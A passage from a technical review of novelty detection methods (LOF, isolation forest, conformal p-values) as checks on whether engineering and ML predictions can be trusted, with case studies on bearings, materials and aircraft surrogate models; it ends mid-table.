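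All the p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration set, so they are slightly correlated. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below its target, again on average over calibration sets. Other standard methods are less robust to this correlation. For example, Fisher's method combines many p-values into a single test of whether a batch contains any novelties. Its false-positive rate is 20.5 per cent, rather than the nominal 5 per cent, when there are three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs and large numbers of both.

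Large batches need large calibration sets. With 199 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 and a target of 10 per cent, the smallest possible p-value, 0.005, is within the limit only when $k$ is at least 50, so the procedure flags either at least 50 inputs or none. With 9,999 calibration inputs, it could flag a single input.

The procedure suits an engineer screening a list of candidate designs better than one who must accept or reject each prediction as it arrives. Some versions handle inputs one at a time, but they detect fewer novelties because they make each decision without the later p-values.

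### Experiments with conformal detectors

Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the method with an isolation forest on the Shuttle data set, a standard benchmark, using 1,000 calibration inputs and a target false discovery rate of 20 per cent. The actual rate was 18 per cent, and the detector caught 99 per cent of the anomalies.

Other data sets are much harder. In *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024) tested three detectors on eight data sets with a target of 10 per cent. They compared using a separate calibration set with resampling. Resampling fits many detectors to random samples of the data and scores each input using only the detectors fitted without it, so every normal input can be used for both fitting and calibration. The table shows the average share of anomalies caught on four of the data sets. The resampling columns use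 the bootstrap version that keeps all the fitted detectors.

| Data set | Isolation forest, separate calibration set | Isolation forest, resampling | Nearest-neighbour distance, separate calibration set | Nearest-neighbour distance, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 3% | 35% | 7% | 64% |
| Ionosphere | 0.1% | 2% | 0.6% | 25% |
| Breast | 22% | 52% | 35% | 77% |
| Musk | 8% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

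The average false discovery rate was at most 10.4 per cent in all these cases, so it does not show which detector is useful. On Musk, the distance score caught all the anomalies, while the forest caught almost none. On Thyroid, another of the eight datasets, the forest caught 54 per cent with a separate calibration set and the distance score caught less than 7 per cent.

Resampling helped most on small data sets. WBC has only 223 inputs, which left at most about 55 for a separate calibration set, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.018. But resampling has no exact guarantee, and in one case a simpler version that fits a final detector to all the data had a false discovery rate of 19 per cent, nearly twice the target.

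*Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) avoids the split in a different way and keeps an exact guarantee. Its method fits the scoring rule to the reference data and the new inputs together, and replaces p-values with e-values, evidence scores that average at most 1 for normal inputs. It detected more novelties than earlier methods when reference data were scarce, and a weighted version handles a shift in conditions if the engineer knows what the shift is. The method has to refit the scoring rule for each new batch, which makes it awkward for a detector built into a machine.

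A single threshold for all conditions can also miss a value that is unusual only in its context, such as a high coolant temperature at idle. In *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare each input mainly with others recorded under similar conditions. They tested this on hourly bicycle rentals, where a normal count for the morning rush would be unusual at night. They added artificial novelties and set a target false discovery rate of 20 per cent. With prediction errors as scores, their method detected 57 per cent of the novelties, compared with 26 per cent for the ordinary conformal p-value, and both kept the false discovery rate below the target. An earlier method that also used local comparisons detected 39 per cent, but its false discovery rate was 24 per cent, which they attribute to dependence between readings over time.

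### Choosing a threshold without knowing the threat

Calibration on normal inputs controls the number of flags, but an engineer would rather set the threshold where it best separates wrong predictions from right ones. That requires examples of wrong predictions, and the most important failures may be ones nobody has foreseen. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) measured how much worse monitors perform when thresholds are set without examples of the failures they will face. It tested 24 monitors for image classifiers, combining three data sets, two network designs and four scoring methods. Each monitor faced nine threats: three sets of unfamiliar images, three kinds of image degradation and three kinds of deliberate attack. A monitor succeeded if it rejected wrong classifications and accepted correct ones, whether or not the image was novel.

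Each threshold was chosen using one of four sets of examples, which contained ordinary data alone or ordinary data plus the tested threat, the other eight threats, or all nine. Thresholds worked best when chosen using ordinary data and the tested threat alone. Adding the tested threat to a set that already included the other eight made no significant difference, because its examples were a small part of the mixture.

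The result also depended on the quantity they maximised. At first they used F1, and in 116 of 864 experiments this produced a threshold that rejected every input. If 90 per cent of the examples are wrong predictions, rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.95. They then tried balancing the examples before computing F1, and also tried the g-mean,

$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}},$$

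where recall is the share of wrong predictions rejected and specificity is the share of correct ones accepted. Rejecting everything gives a specificity of 0 and therefore a g-mean of 0. Balanced F1 led to lower thresholds that caught more errors, and the g-mean to fewer unnecessary rejections.

When the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend using ordinary data alone to set the threshold, choosing the value that maximises the g-mean. In testing, this gave better g-mean scores than adding data from other threats and maximising balanced F1, with no significant difference in F1. The other threats ranged from changes that barely affected the classifier to invisible changes that fooled it. In the example Dang and colleagues examined, this range spread the scores of both right and wrong predictions so widely that the threshold was set in the wrong place.

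They also tested the common practice of accepting 95 per cent of correct predictions, which is similar to choosing a 5 per cent false-flag rate. This rejected fewer correct predictions than the g-mean threshold but missed more errors, and the overall balance was worse. An engineer can apply the g-mean to a bracket model by running the full simulation for each calibration input and recording which predictions have errors above the limit. If the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, though, there may be only a few errors to use in setting the threshold.

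The four scoring methods all used the classifier's outputs or its last hidden layer, and none was LOF or isolation forest. The warning about unrelated threats probably applies to LOF and isolation forest too, since it concerns the examples more than the score. The advice to tune on ordinary errors is less certain to apply to a detector that uses only raw inputs, because errors on familiar inputs may have normal novelty scores.

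## Does an unusual input mean a wrong prediction?

The case for using a novelty score to decide which predictions to trust has three premises:

1. Unfamiliar inputs get high novelty scores.
2. Predictions for unfamiliar inputs tend to be wrong.
3. Predictions for familiar inputs tend to be right.

If all three premises hold, high scores identify the untrustworthy predictions. Earlier sections gave exceptions to the first premise, such as the load of 8 kilonewtons that an isolation forest scores as more normal than some training loads. The other two premises concern the predictive model rather than the detector.

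Engineers can build this argument into a design tool without testing its last two premises. For example, the isolation forest constraints in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* exclude an unusual design even if the prediction for it is accurate.

In the bracket example, a prediction can be right or wrong whether the input is familiar or novel. Suppose the stress rises by 10 megapascals per kilonewton until the bracket buckles at 60 kilonewtons. The engineer fits a straight line to the ten runs and sets an error limit of 5 megapascals.

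| | Prediction within the error limit | Prediction outside the error limit |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 14 kN on a sound bracket: predicted 140 MPa, actual 140 | 14 kN on a cracked bracket: predicted 140 MPa, actual 190 |
| Novel input | 20 kN on a sound bracket: predicted 200 MPa, actual 200 | 100 kN, after buckling: predicted 1,000 MPa, actual far higher |

A perfect novelty detector would flag the loads of 20 and 100 and accept both loads of 14, so it would raise a false alarm at 20 and miss the cracked bracket. Its usefulness depends on how many inputs fall into each cell, which varies by application.

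### Accurate predictions for unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar inputs often lead to larger errors. *A Priori Assessment of Prediction Confidence for Data-Driven Turbulence Modeling* (2016) trained a model on seven fluid flows, one at a time, and tested it on the flow over a series of hills. The error tended to be larger when the training flow was less similar to the test flow. But the study compared only seven flows, each as a whole, so it is weak evidence that an input's distance from the training data can rank individual predictions by their error.

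Errors on unusual inputs may be larger but still small enough to accept. In *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction*, Sanad, Sikal and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that forecasts how many instructions a computer processor will execute per second. When they split the data at random, the average error on test inputs was 0.4 per cent. When they instead held out one program entirely and tested on that, the average rose to 0.9 per cent and the worst errors reached about 26 per cent. Even so, nine in ten predictions for the held-out programs were within 2.3 per cent, partly because a new program can go through phases similar to those of familiar programs. With an error limit of 5 per cent, a detector that flagged everything from a new program would mostly raise false alarms.

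*SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for models that replace simulations, includes a sheet-metal forming example. For representative cases, the mean error in predicted permanent deformation was 0.000209 within the range of conditions used for training and 0.000221 outside it, about 6 per cent higher. The median error was slightly lower outside the range. These figures are for the model that performed best outside the training range, so other models may do worse.

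Predictions like these can stay accurate because many physical responses are smooth or follow a simple law. In an earlier example, a load of 100 kilonewtons on a bracket 50 millimetres thick had the same ratio of load to squared thickness as a training run. If the stress depends only on that ratio, and the model uses the ratio as its input, the prediction will be accurate even though both the load and the thickness are far outside the training data.

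Whether an unusual input leads to a wrong prediction also depends on the type of model. At 20 kilonewtons, the straight line correctly predicts 200 megapascals. A model made of decision trees can't continue a trend beyond its training data, so it would predict about 160, the stress at 16 kilonewtons. LOF gives the load the same score in both cases, because the score doesn't depend on the predictive model.

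*Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) shows this failure in a tree-based model for Australian weather stations. In March 2023, the dew point (a measure of humidity) at Archerfield Airport fell below every value in the training period, and the model greatly overestimated it. The study flagged every forecast whose most important input was outside its training range. At almost all stations, these forecasts had larger errors than average, and at one station their root-mean-square error was about twice as large.

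However, the flagged forecasts made up only about 0.5 per cent of the total. If their root-mean-square error is twice the usual, they account for about 2 per cent of the total squared error, and the other 98 per cent comes from forecasts that this check accepts.

### Wrong predictions for familiar inputs

The weather study also looked for errors under familiar conditions. It fitted a decision tree to the model's training errors to find combinations of conditions, such as a range of wind speeds at certain hours, where the errors were at least twice the average. Those conditions covered 7.3 per cent of new forecasts, about fifteen times as many as the range check had flagged. These forecasts had root-mean-square errors 1.1 to 1.7 times the average, depending on the station.

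Some errors on familiar inputs come from noise. If measured stresses at the same load vary with a standard deviation of 4 megapascals, even a model that predicts the average perfectly will exceed an error limit of 5 megapascals about 21 per cent of the time. More training data at that load would make the input more familiar without reducing those errors. Test-rig data have this problem, unlike data from a simulation that always gives the same answer for the same input.

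A model can also fit part of its training data poorly. Sanad and colleagues grouped their training inputs into 32 clusters and measured the network's error in each. Programs whose inputs fell mostly in one low-error cluster had average errors below 0.3 per cent. The inputs of one program, ocean_cp, fell within a few high-error clusters, and its average error was 1.22 per cent. A detector fitted to the same data could classify inputs from both the low-error and high-error clusters as normal.

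A missing variable has a similar effect. If the training data contain both cracked and sound brackets but do not record which is which, the stresses at 14 kilonewtons will vary widely, and an engineer can see that something is wrong. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) therefore estimates the probability that an input is an outlier and the probability that it lies where the correct answers vary widely. Suppose these are 0.02 and 0.90 for the load of 14. If they are independent, the probability that at least one problem applies is 0.902, but LOF provides evidence only about the first probability, 0.02. If every bracket in the training data was sound, a crack in a new bracket will not raise either estimate.

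The relationship between input and output can also change after training. Suppose a model trained on data from a new pump predicts the pump's flow from its speed. As the pump wears, the flow at 1,500 revolutions per minute drops from 50 to 42 litres per second. The novelty score depends only on the speed, so it stays the same, but the prediction is now 8 litres per second too high.

Researchers call this concept drift, or real drift. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that many methods advertised as detecting it monitor only the inputs, on the assumption that the inputs will change at the same time. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that, without correct answers, only drift that alters the inputs can be detected. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) says that detecting a changed relationship typically requires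 labelled data. For the pump, that means measuring the flow from time to time and comparing it with the prediction.

### Judging detectors by the errors they catch

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge a detector by how many wrong predictions it catches, not by how well it separates two sources of data. They call detecting wrong predictions out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly.

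They paired each of three image collections with nine sets of altered or unfamiliar images: three with new kinds of object, three with changes such as blur or brightness, and three with deliberate attacks. Using two networks for each pairing gave 54 scenarios. They then used the known source of each image to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which flagged every image from the altered or unfamiliar set and no others.

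When the images showed new kinds of object, every flag was justified, because the network had no correct class to choose. But the perfect detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most of these scenarios, since the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. The detector missed a larger share in the scenarios with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

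One of their examples shows how much the result depends on the size of the change. A network classified 93.7 per cent of ordinary images correctly, 80.4 per cent after a moderate increase in brightness and 37.9 per cent after a large one. A detector that flags exactly the brightened images has an out-of-distribution AUROC of 1 for either increase. In a test with equal numbers of ordinary and moderately brightened images, it catches 76 per cent of the network's errors, and about 80 per cent of its flags are false alarms. With the large increase, it catches 91 per cent of the errors, and 38 per cent of its flags are false alarms.

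Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, and the rankings depended on whether the task was to catch wrong predictions or out-of-distribution images. Outside-the-Box flags an image if its hidden-layer values fall outside boxes drawn around the training values. It caught the largest share of wrong predictions but did not stand out at catching out-of-distribution images. An engineer who chose a detector from the usual out-of-distribution results could therefore pick the wrong one. None of the six was LOF or isolation forest, but the result for the perfect detector applies to any method meant to recognise unfamiliar data.

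Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the same standard to a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their input check flagged an image if its brightness, colour saturation, entropy or amount of edges was extreme compared with the training images. Their internal check drew boxes around the last-layer values from correct detections and flagged any values outside them. The table gives some results as percentages of all test images.

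| Test images | Wrong predictions | Errors caught, input check | False alarms, input check | Errors caught, internal check | False alarms, internal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Slight random noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

On unaltered images, the network was wrong on 21 per cent of the images that the input check flagged. It was wrong on 20 per cent of all images, so flagging at random would have worked almost as well. It was wrong on 38 per cent of the images that the internal check flagged. With slight noise, the input check caught every error but rejected 99.8 per cent of the images. With medium blur, the network was wrong on 31 per cent of the images that the input check flagged, which is worse than flagging at random.

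Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because these are rare in practice. They deliberately kept the input check simple by testing each property separately, so LOF fitted to all four properties together might perform differently. Still, the check identified the noisy images perfectly but did not help determine which of them the network would predict correctly.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that failure is harder to define when a model predicts a quantity instead of a class. For an engineering model, a prediction fails when its error exceeds the error limit, so an engineer can run the same kind of test.

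### Limits of features and uncertainty

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises detectors built on a trained classifier because they do not test whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based methods measure whether the input's hidden-layer values are far from those of the training data, and uncertainty-based methods measure whether the classifier's choice of class is uncertain.

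A network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, for example, did not need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When Li and colleagues gave it images of dogs, its hidden-layer values overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a distance-based detector had an AUROC of only 0.537.

Li and colleagues measured how common such overlaps are using an "oracle", a linear classifier trained with the correct labels, which a real detector would lack. They took hidden-layer values from four networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, for familiar images and three sets of unfamiliar ones. They trained the oracle to separate familiar from unfamiliar values, then tested it on values it had not been trained on. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as irreducible, though a classifier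 with a curved boundary might do somewhat better.

A second version of the experiment looked at irrelevant features. The researchers used the unfamiliar images to find the combinations of hidden-layer values that best distinguished them from familiar ones, then recomputed the distance using only those combinations. This raised the AUROC by an average of more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. But the combinations that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on the others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

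Uncertainty did not reliably indicate whether an image was unfamiliar. The classifiers gave uncertain predictions for familiar photographs that contained several objects, and confident predictions for many unfamiliar images. Across 14 networks, uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

Only some of these problems apply to LOF and isolation forest on raw inputs. These detectors don't use the classifier's confidence, so they can't flag an input as novel just because its class is ambiguous. Raw inputs also keep any evidence that a network's training would have discarded. A variable that nobody measured is still missing from both the raw inputs and the network's features. Irrelevant features remain just as much of a problem, because which variables are most useful depends on what goes wrong.

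Li and colleagues' objection to density estimates also applies. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ comes from another source are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{other source})}{p(x \mid \text{training source})}.$$

A detector fitted only to normal data can estimate only the denominator, which is how common an input is in normal operation. In the earlier example of a load sensor jammed at 3 kilonewtons, suppose the sensor is jammed 1 per cent of the time and, when working, reads 3 once in 200 times. About two thirds of all readings of 3 then come from the jammed sensor. To calculate this, the engineer has to know how often the sensor jams and what it reads when it does.

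Li and colleagues want better ways to recognise data from other distributions, whereas Guérin and colleagues want detectors that find prediction errors. The error matters more to an engineer deciding whether to use a stress prediction, so overlap between the hidden-layer values of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is harmless if the prediction is right.

### Comparison with ensembles and error prediction

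Despite these limits, novelty scores are useful in practice because they can be computed without knowing the correct answers, and they can catch inputs for which the predictive model gives a wrong prediction with high confidence.

The usual alternative that needs no extra labels is an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. If their predictions disagree, the engineer treats the answer as doubtful. This check takes the models' behaviour into account, but all of them can make the same mistake. If the engineer fits several straight lines to different selections of the bracket runs, every line wrongly predicts 1,000 megapascals at 100 kilonewtons, while LOF gives that load a very high score. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training and for every prediction.

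More training data can make this worse, because the models in an ensemble become more alike as the training set grows, even on inputs unlike anything in it. Li and colleagues tested a related method, which estimates the uncertainty in a model's parameters, and found that it became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they added familiar ones to the training set.

If correct answers are available, an engineer can estimate the risk of error directly. Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, count a prediction as bad when its error $E$ exceeds the error limit, $\epsilon$. The ideal detector would reject a prediction whenever

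$$P(E > \epsilon \mid X = x) > \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how cautious it is. Nobody knows this probability exactly, so they estimated how widely the correct answers vary at each input. They then trained another network to compensate for flaws in the estimates, using examples of good and bad predictions from the training data.

The test used eight public data sets, with ten random splits of each. The table shows four engineering examples at the middle of three error limits.

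| Data set | Predictions outside the limit | AUROC | Acceptable predictions flagged when catching 90% of bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval propulsion | 1.4% | 0.973 | 9% |
| Yacht | 35.8% | 0.944 | 11% |
| Concrete | 9.6% | 0.835 | 43% |
| Power plant | 9.2% | 0.722 | 67% |

The best results are impressive, but false alarms still outnumber correct ones because large errors are rare. In 1,000 naval predictions, the detector would catch about 13 of the 14 bad ones and flag about 89 acceptable ones. The weaker results may reflect a limit on any detector, because if the risk of a large error is the same at every input, a detector can't learn which inputs are riskier.

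The random splits also mean that the test inputs resembled the training inputs, so these results are for mostly familiar inputs, where a novelty score is least useful. An error predictor learns from examples, as the original model does, and can be just as wrong on inputs unlike them. A network trained on errors at 0 to 16 kilonewtons has no data on errors at 100. An engineer with enough labelled data could therefore use an error predictor for familiar inputs and a novelty score to recognise when to stop relying on that predictor.

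Sanad and colleagues' method assigns each new input to the most probable of the 32 clusters and reports an error bound that held for 90 per cent of that cluster's training inputs. On unfamiliar programs, the actual error was within the bound about 94 per cent of the time, and the bounds were about 17 per cent tighter than a single bound for all inputs. But the method also assigns a cluster to inputs that are far from all 32, and bases their bounds on training inputs they do not resemble. Combining the method with a novelty score could catch those cases.

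A simpler way to use known errors is to remove badly predicted examples before fitting the detector. *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (2021) removes the 10 per cent of training points with the largest errors, then bases its trust score on the distance to the similar points that remain. When Guérin and colleagues tried the same idea with Outside-the-Box, removing misclassified training images raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no change in precision.

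Removing the bad examples helps LOF only if they occupy a region of their own. Suppose the bracket model is wrong only at 14 kilonewtons, and the engineer removes that run. With $k=2$, a new load of 14 has neighbours at 13 and 15 and scores 0.8, so LOF still treats it as normal. Checking the model's errors on the nearest training runs can be more direct, although a flexible model may have small errors on its own training data. In the weather study, forecasts flagged because of large errors at the three nearest training points had root-mean-square errors between 0.6 and 1.5 times the average, so at some stations the flagged forecasts were more accurate than the rest.

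### Filtering by similarity to the training data

If unfamiliar inputs tend to produce worse predictions, discarding the least familiar ones should make the remaining predictions more accurate. Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025), in *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, tested this with a similarity score called SAGE. They trained a network to compress each input into a few numbers, reconstruct the input from them and perform a prediction task. The score combines the compressed input's distance to the nearest training points, the reconstruction error and the uncertainty of the network's prediction.

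For each measure, they calculated the share of training points with a more extreme value, then used the geometric mean of the three shares as the score. If the shares are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, the score is $(0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.05)^{1/3} \approx 0.22$. A low score therefore means an unusual input, the reverse of a novelty score.

SAGE filtered inputs for separate predictive models. A model for handwritten digits had an F1 of 0.99 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on images altered by noise, blur and other changes. Removing images with SAGE scores below 0.05 raised the F1 on altered images to 0.90. On altered photographs of animals and vehicles, removing those with scores below 0.2 raised average precision, which summarises precision across all classification thresholds, from 0.44 to 0.86. Filtering also reduced the error of a model that estimates the age of abalone from body measurements,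 even on unaltered data.

These gains are evidence that similarity is linked to accuracy, since removing inputs at random would leave average performance about the same. They also support the claim that distance can catch confident mistakes. The network was completely confident about some images of pure noise, but the distance and reconstruction measures flagged them.

However, the filter kept only a minority of the altered digits, because most of them scored close to zero. The alterations also made some errors almost certain. For example, the researchers doubled or halved all the abalone measurements but left the correct answers unchanged. If an optimiser proposed a larger bracket, the correct stress would change too, and a good model might predict the change.

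SAGE also uses the network's own uncertainty, so its results don't show how well LOF or isolation forest would do alone. SAGE failed on a small group of digits that the researchers called imposters and left out of the main analysis. For example, a handwritten 5 flipped upside down can look like an ordinary 2, so the predictive model reads it as a 2, and the digit's similarity score gives no warning.

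## What trials in engineering have found

Engineers use LOF and isolation forest for two tasks that are easy to confuse. In fault finding, they look for signs that a machine has changed, such as unusual vibration from a damaged bearing. In prediction checking, they look for inputs on which a predictive model's error exceeds the error limit.

A detector's success at finding faults is only indirect evidence that it can check predictions. Suppose a model predicts a bearing's temperature from its speed, load and vibration. Damage to a raceway (the track the rollers run on) changes the vibration, and a detector that flags the change has found a fault, but the temperature prediction may still be accurate enough. If someone instead switches to a thicker grease, the vibration may look normal while the prediction is ten degrees too low.

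### Damaged bearings

Di Maggio, Brusa and Delprete (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Rotating Machinery*, tested both detectors on an industrial roller bearing at the Politecnico di Torino. They cut a pit 2 millimetres wide and 0.5 millimetres deep into the inner raceway, the outer raceway or a roller. They recorded the vibration of damaged and undamaged bearings for 30 seconds at each of 40 combinations of speed and load. They divided the recordings into overlapping segments of 0.2 seconds and summarised each with 11 statistics, such as its average strength and highest peak.

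Each detector was fitted to 5,980 undamaged segments and tested on another 5,980 segments, of which 598 came from damaged bearings. Over five repetitions, isolation forest caught the most damage (the highest recall) but also flagged many normal segments. LOF, with $k=20$, had the highest precision, accuracy and F1. The other detectors were a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, and an elliptic envelope, which fits a single bell-shaped distribution. A fixed limit on vibration speed of 4.5 millimetres per second, adapted from an ISO standard, caught about as much damage as the weaker detectors and produced far too many false flags.

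A higher threshold would have given isolation forest fewer false flags and lower recall. But LOF also had the largest area under the precision–recall curve, which covers every threshold, so its overall advantage did not depend on the thresholds used.

The normal test segments came from the same speeds and loads as the training segments. Each segment also shared half its signal with the next one. If the researchers split the segments at random, about three quarters of the normal test segments overlapped with at least one training segment. Normal data from another day or another bearing would probably differ more from the training data, so the detectors would raise more false flags.

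Damage was also much more common in the test than it would be in service. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of damaged segments and flags 2 per cent of normal ones. About 82 per cent of its flags are correct if one segment in ten is damaged, as in this test, but only about 4 per cent are correct if one in 1,000 is damaged.

### A vibrating actuator

A maintenance team may also want to know how far a machine has moved from its normal condition. Priarone, Albertin and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Novelty Detection Methods Benchmarking with Wavelet Decomposition*, compared six algorithms on this task. They mounted an accelerometer on a shaker and drove it with a mixture of nine frequencies at five strengths, from 0.25 to 1.25 volts. They also recorded a second mixture, with the frequencies in different proportions, at three strengths. They converted each one-second record into 70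 features, 64 of which measured the signal's strength in different frequency bands.

They fitted the algorithms to 100 records at the lowest strength, then scored 106 more records at that strength and 206 at the highest. They rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 so that the algorithms could be compared. The table gives the results on the original 70 features.

| Algorithm | Average score, normal records | Average score, strongest vibration | Difference |
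|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.003 | 0.980 | 0.978 |
| DBSCAN | 0.012 | 0.983 | 0.972 |
| K-means | 0.006 | 0.969 | 0.962 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.000 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| Isolation forest | 0.118 | 0.889 | 0.772 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.316 | 1.000 | 0.684 |

LOF had the largest difference, by a small margin. The DBSCAN score is the distance to the nearest training record that the algorithm did not discard as noise, so plain distance did almost as well as LOF's relative density.

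The isolation forest score jumped from 0.118 to 0.889 when the vibration first changed, then stayed nearly constant as the vibration grew stronger. The bracket loads showed the same pattern, because the forest makes no cuts outside the training range. Such a jump may be enough for a simple alarm, but it doesn't show how serious the change is. The LOF score kept rising as the vibration grew stronger.

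LOF took about 16 times as long as isolation forest to score a record. When Priarone and colleagues compressed the 70 features into three, LOF became faster than isolation forest had been on all 70, but its difference fell to 0.881.

The strongest vibration had five times the amplitude of the training records, which is easy to detect, so the experiment is better evidence of how the scores grow than of whether either method would detect a small fault.

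### When a novelty is harmless

The actuator benchmark is part of Albertin's (2026) doctoral thesis, *AI-Based Novelty Detection for Industrial and Robotic Applications*, which describes false positives as the significant remaining problem for novelty detection. A new condition is not necessarily a fault. Albertin suggests adding conditions that experts judge harmless to the detector's normal data so that they no longer cause alarms.

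Adding flagged readings to the detector's data once an engineer has confirmed they are normal is sensible for fault finding but can be dangerous for prediction checking. Suppose a pump starts running at a new speed, and an engineer confirms that nothing is wrong with it. Adding readings at that speed to the detector's data stops the flags, but the model that predicts the pump's flow still has no training examples there, so its predictions are no better. Before adding the readings, the engineer should measure the flow at the new speed and either confirm that the model's errors are within the limit or retrain it.

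### Density and prediction errors in materials models

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, compared a novelty score directly with prediction errors. They did not use LOF or isolation forest. Their score comes from kernel density estimation, the method of placing a small curve on every training point that Bishop's procedure can also use. If $\text{KDE}(x)$ is the estimated density at input $x$, the score is

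$$d = 1 - \frac{\text{KDE}(x)}{\text{highest KDE at any training point}}.$$

The score $d$ is 0 where the training data are densest. The curve around each training point drops to exactly zero at a fixed distance, called the bandwidth, so $d$ is 1 for any input with no training point within that distance. For the ten bracket loads and a bandwidth of 3 kilonewtons, a new load of 5 has a $d$ of 0.63. New loads of 8, 20 and 100 all have a $d$ of 1, so the score flags all three but can't rank them.

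The researchers trained four types of predictive model on each of five datasets, four of materials data and one synthetic. The materials models predicted how easily foreign atoms move through metals, how radiation makes steel brittle, the strength of steels, and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting. To obtain unfamiliar test inputs, they grouped similar materials, left out one group at a time and trained on the rest. They also used ordinary random splits.

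They tested whether low values of $d$ identified predictions with acceptable errors and, separately, materials chemically similar to the training data. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for each task. A random score would have an expected area equal to the share of acceptable or similar cases, shown in brackets.

| Data | Finding chemically similar materials | Finding acceptable predictions, range over four models |
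|---|---|---|
| Atoms moving through metals | 0.68 (0.50) | 0.90–0.96 (0.48–0.59) |
| Radiation damage in steel | 1.00 (0.50) | 0.86–0.92 (0.63–0.74) |
| Strength of steels | 0.99 (0.50) | 0.62–0.83 (0.45–0.64) |
| Superconductors | 0.84–0.97 (0.50) | 0.61–0.79 (0.43–0.62) |

For steel strength, the score separated similar and foreign alloys almost perfectly but was much less useful for finding acceptable predictions. For atoms moving through metals, it was better at finding acceptable predictions than at separating similar and foreign materials. The two tasks used different test materials, so the areas are not strictly comparable. Even so, an engineer who judged the score only by how well it recognised foreign materials would have trusted it more for steel strength, where it was worse at finding errors.

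In all 20 combinations of data and model, the score helped identify acceptable predictions. The best results would be valuable in practice. For a random forest (a predictive model made of many decision trees) trained on the atom data, about 430 of every 1,000 test predictions had unacceptable errors. Flagging inputs with scores above the best threshold would catch about 410 of them and raise about 60 false alarms.

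In other cases, the threshold was no better than accepting every prediction. Schultz and colleagues chose it to maximise F1, with acceptable predictions as the positive class. For a random forest predicting steel strength, 64 per cent of predictions were acceptable. Accepting them all gives a precision of 0.64, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.78, and no stricter threshold gave a higher F1. The same thing happened in 7 of the 20 combinations. They recommend a stricter threshold in such cases, chosen to reach a required precision.

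The error limit was lenient, equal to the average error of a model that always predicts the mean of the correct answers. If steel strengths in a data set differ from their mean by 200 megapascals on average, an error of 190 counts as acceptable. When the researchers cut the limit to a quarter for one model on synthetic data, the score still worked, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.73. At a hundredth of the original limit, precision fell to 0.19, and almost all predictions exceeded the limit, including those for familiar inputs.

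The link between $d$ and error was much clearer for groups of predictions. The researchers sorted the predictions by $d$, divided them into about ten groups and calculated the root-mean-square error of each. In 16 of the 20 combinations, a single threshold on $d$ perfectly separated the acceptable groups from the others. They warn that the separation may look better than it is because they chose the threshold using the same groups. The results are good evidence that average error rises where training data are sparser, but an engineer usually has to accept or reject one prediction at a time, and individual errors vary widely within a group.

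These results support Bishop's use of density more directly than they support LOF, which can treat an input in a sparse region as normal.

### Aircraft design

In *SmOOD*, Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues (2022) also looked for prediction errors, but with a detector that examines the predictive model. Working with the aircraft maker Bombardier, they trained neural networks to replace a slow simulation that had 15 design variables, such as wing shape and engine thrust. The networks predicted maximum take-off weight, time to climb to cruising height, and the runway length needed for a safe take-off.

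SmOOD makes small random changes to a design and measures how much the network's output and its slope change. The simulation responds smoothly to most small changes, so a network that responds sharply may be wrong. A classifier, trained on designs whose errors are known, then identifies suspicious responses. SmOOD is therefore an error predictor that needs labelled examples, unlike LOF or isolation forest. The paper calls the designs SmOOD is meant to detect "out-of-distribution", but defines them as designs with unusually large errors, whether or not their inputs are unusual.

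| Predicted quantity | Test designs with large errors | Large errors caught | Flags that were correct | Reduction in root-mean-square error |
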